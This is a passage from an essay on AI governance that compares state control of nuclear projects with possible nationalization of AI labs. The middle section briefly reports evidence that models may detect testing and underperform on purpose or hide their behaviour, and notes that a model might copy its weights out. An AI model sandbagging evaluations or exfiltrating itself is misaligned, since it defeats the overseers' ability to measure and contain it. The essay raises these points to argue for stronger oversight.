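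Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses the history more cautiously, as a reference case for people trying to develop AI and other technologies that could transform the world. He chose it partly because scientists in several countries knew in advance how much the bomb might matter. One well-documented case is useful for finding possibilities that nobody had considered, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they happen. The war also made the bomb project unusual.

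### Money, customers and staff

The most obvious difference from 1942 is the amount of private money. The first federal uranium grant was $6,000, and Power Jets cost the British government £135,000. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Buying several such companies would be very expensive, and taking them without payment would lead to years of litigation. But the Army did not buy the University of Chicago or Du Pont. It took control through contracts, so the high price of AI companies protects their shareholders much better than their freedom to make safety decisions.

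Investors also put pressure on safety decisions. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A state project could ignore quarterly results, but history suggests it would have its own deadlines. The R101 airship's schedule was tied to Lord Thomson's flight to India, and the Trinity test's to President Truman's meeting at Potsdam.

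Unlike the wartime bomb, AI models have many everyday users, who can discover faults that the makers missed. Amazon apparently did so with Fable 5. A government that moved the most capable models into secret facilities would reduce the danger from careless or criminal users, but it would also lose these outside critics. Opponents of the AEC's cooling rules needed public hearings to expose doubts that the agency's own experts already had. The Cairo Review adds that unpredictable American restrictions could lead users to turn to Chinese models, which Washington cannot restrict in the same way.

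AI researchers can also leave more easily than the gas chemists whom the Army made officers in 1918. Coxon resigned and publicly criticised his former employer. Amodei describes a milder form of pressure, in which he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He is praising his own company's strategy, but firms competing for scarce researchers would plausibly listen to them.

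A single national project would weaken that pressure because it would have no domestic rival. Its staff would probably need security clearances, and anyone who left could say little about what they had seen. Even now, a training run can continue after one researcher resigns. Researchers' freedom to leave still gives a government some reason for restraint. Most of Frank Whittle's senior engineers left after the state bought Power Jets and changed its work. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing has been reluctant to take over its own AI companies partly because the best engineers might leave or work more slowly.

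### Hazards that are hard to measure, and a state that wants the product

Reactor engineers could measure neutrons and knew roughly how a chain reaction would grow. Physicists could also calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which was a worst case. AI developers have no comparable theory. New abilities can surprise the people who train a model, and experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the NRC requires the expected frequency of a large core meltdown to be below once in 10,000 years. Nobody can reliably calculate such a number for an AI model.

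Testing is also difficult because AI models, unlike uranium, may behave differently when they are being measured. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and they may then perform worse on purpose or hide what they would do in normal use. A model can therefore pass a test and still be dangerous. A regulator would need to understand a model's training and internal workings as well as its test results, which is a good argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

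Distance and containment also work less well for AI than for reactors. Groves could put 20 miles between a reactor and a town, but someone can steal a model's weights over a network, and a capable model might copy itself out. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. The government could provide that help without also deciding whether the model is safe.

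The speed of AI development also makes outside review harder. The AEC's hearing on emergency cooling lasted about a year and a half. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A model might be obsolete before a hearing as long as the AEC's ended. Licensed testers could work faster, but they would need access before training as well as before release.

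These differences make the nuclear record a poor guide to particular safety techniques for AI. They may also worsen an institutional problem seen with reactors, where private companies and governments that wanted to go ahead chose the optimistic estimate of risk. An organisation can do this more easily when nobody can calculate the risk.

The American government already wants the companies' AI models. According to reports from June 2026, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Defense Department wanted Claude without Anthropic's two restrictions, and the department's chief technology officer sits on the Super Intelligence Force. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. An agency that depends on a model will find it hard to withdraw the model over a safety problem, just as the AEC found it hard to stop a reactor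 that made plutonium.

But the state is less united than it was during the war. One court ruled against the department, members of Congress are proposing laws the President does not want, and journalists can report on the argument as it happens. Those checks would be much weaker inside a classified project, where judges and legislators would have to rely more heavily on information from the project itself.
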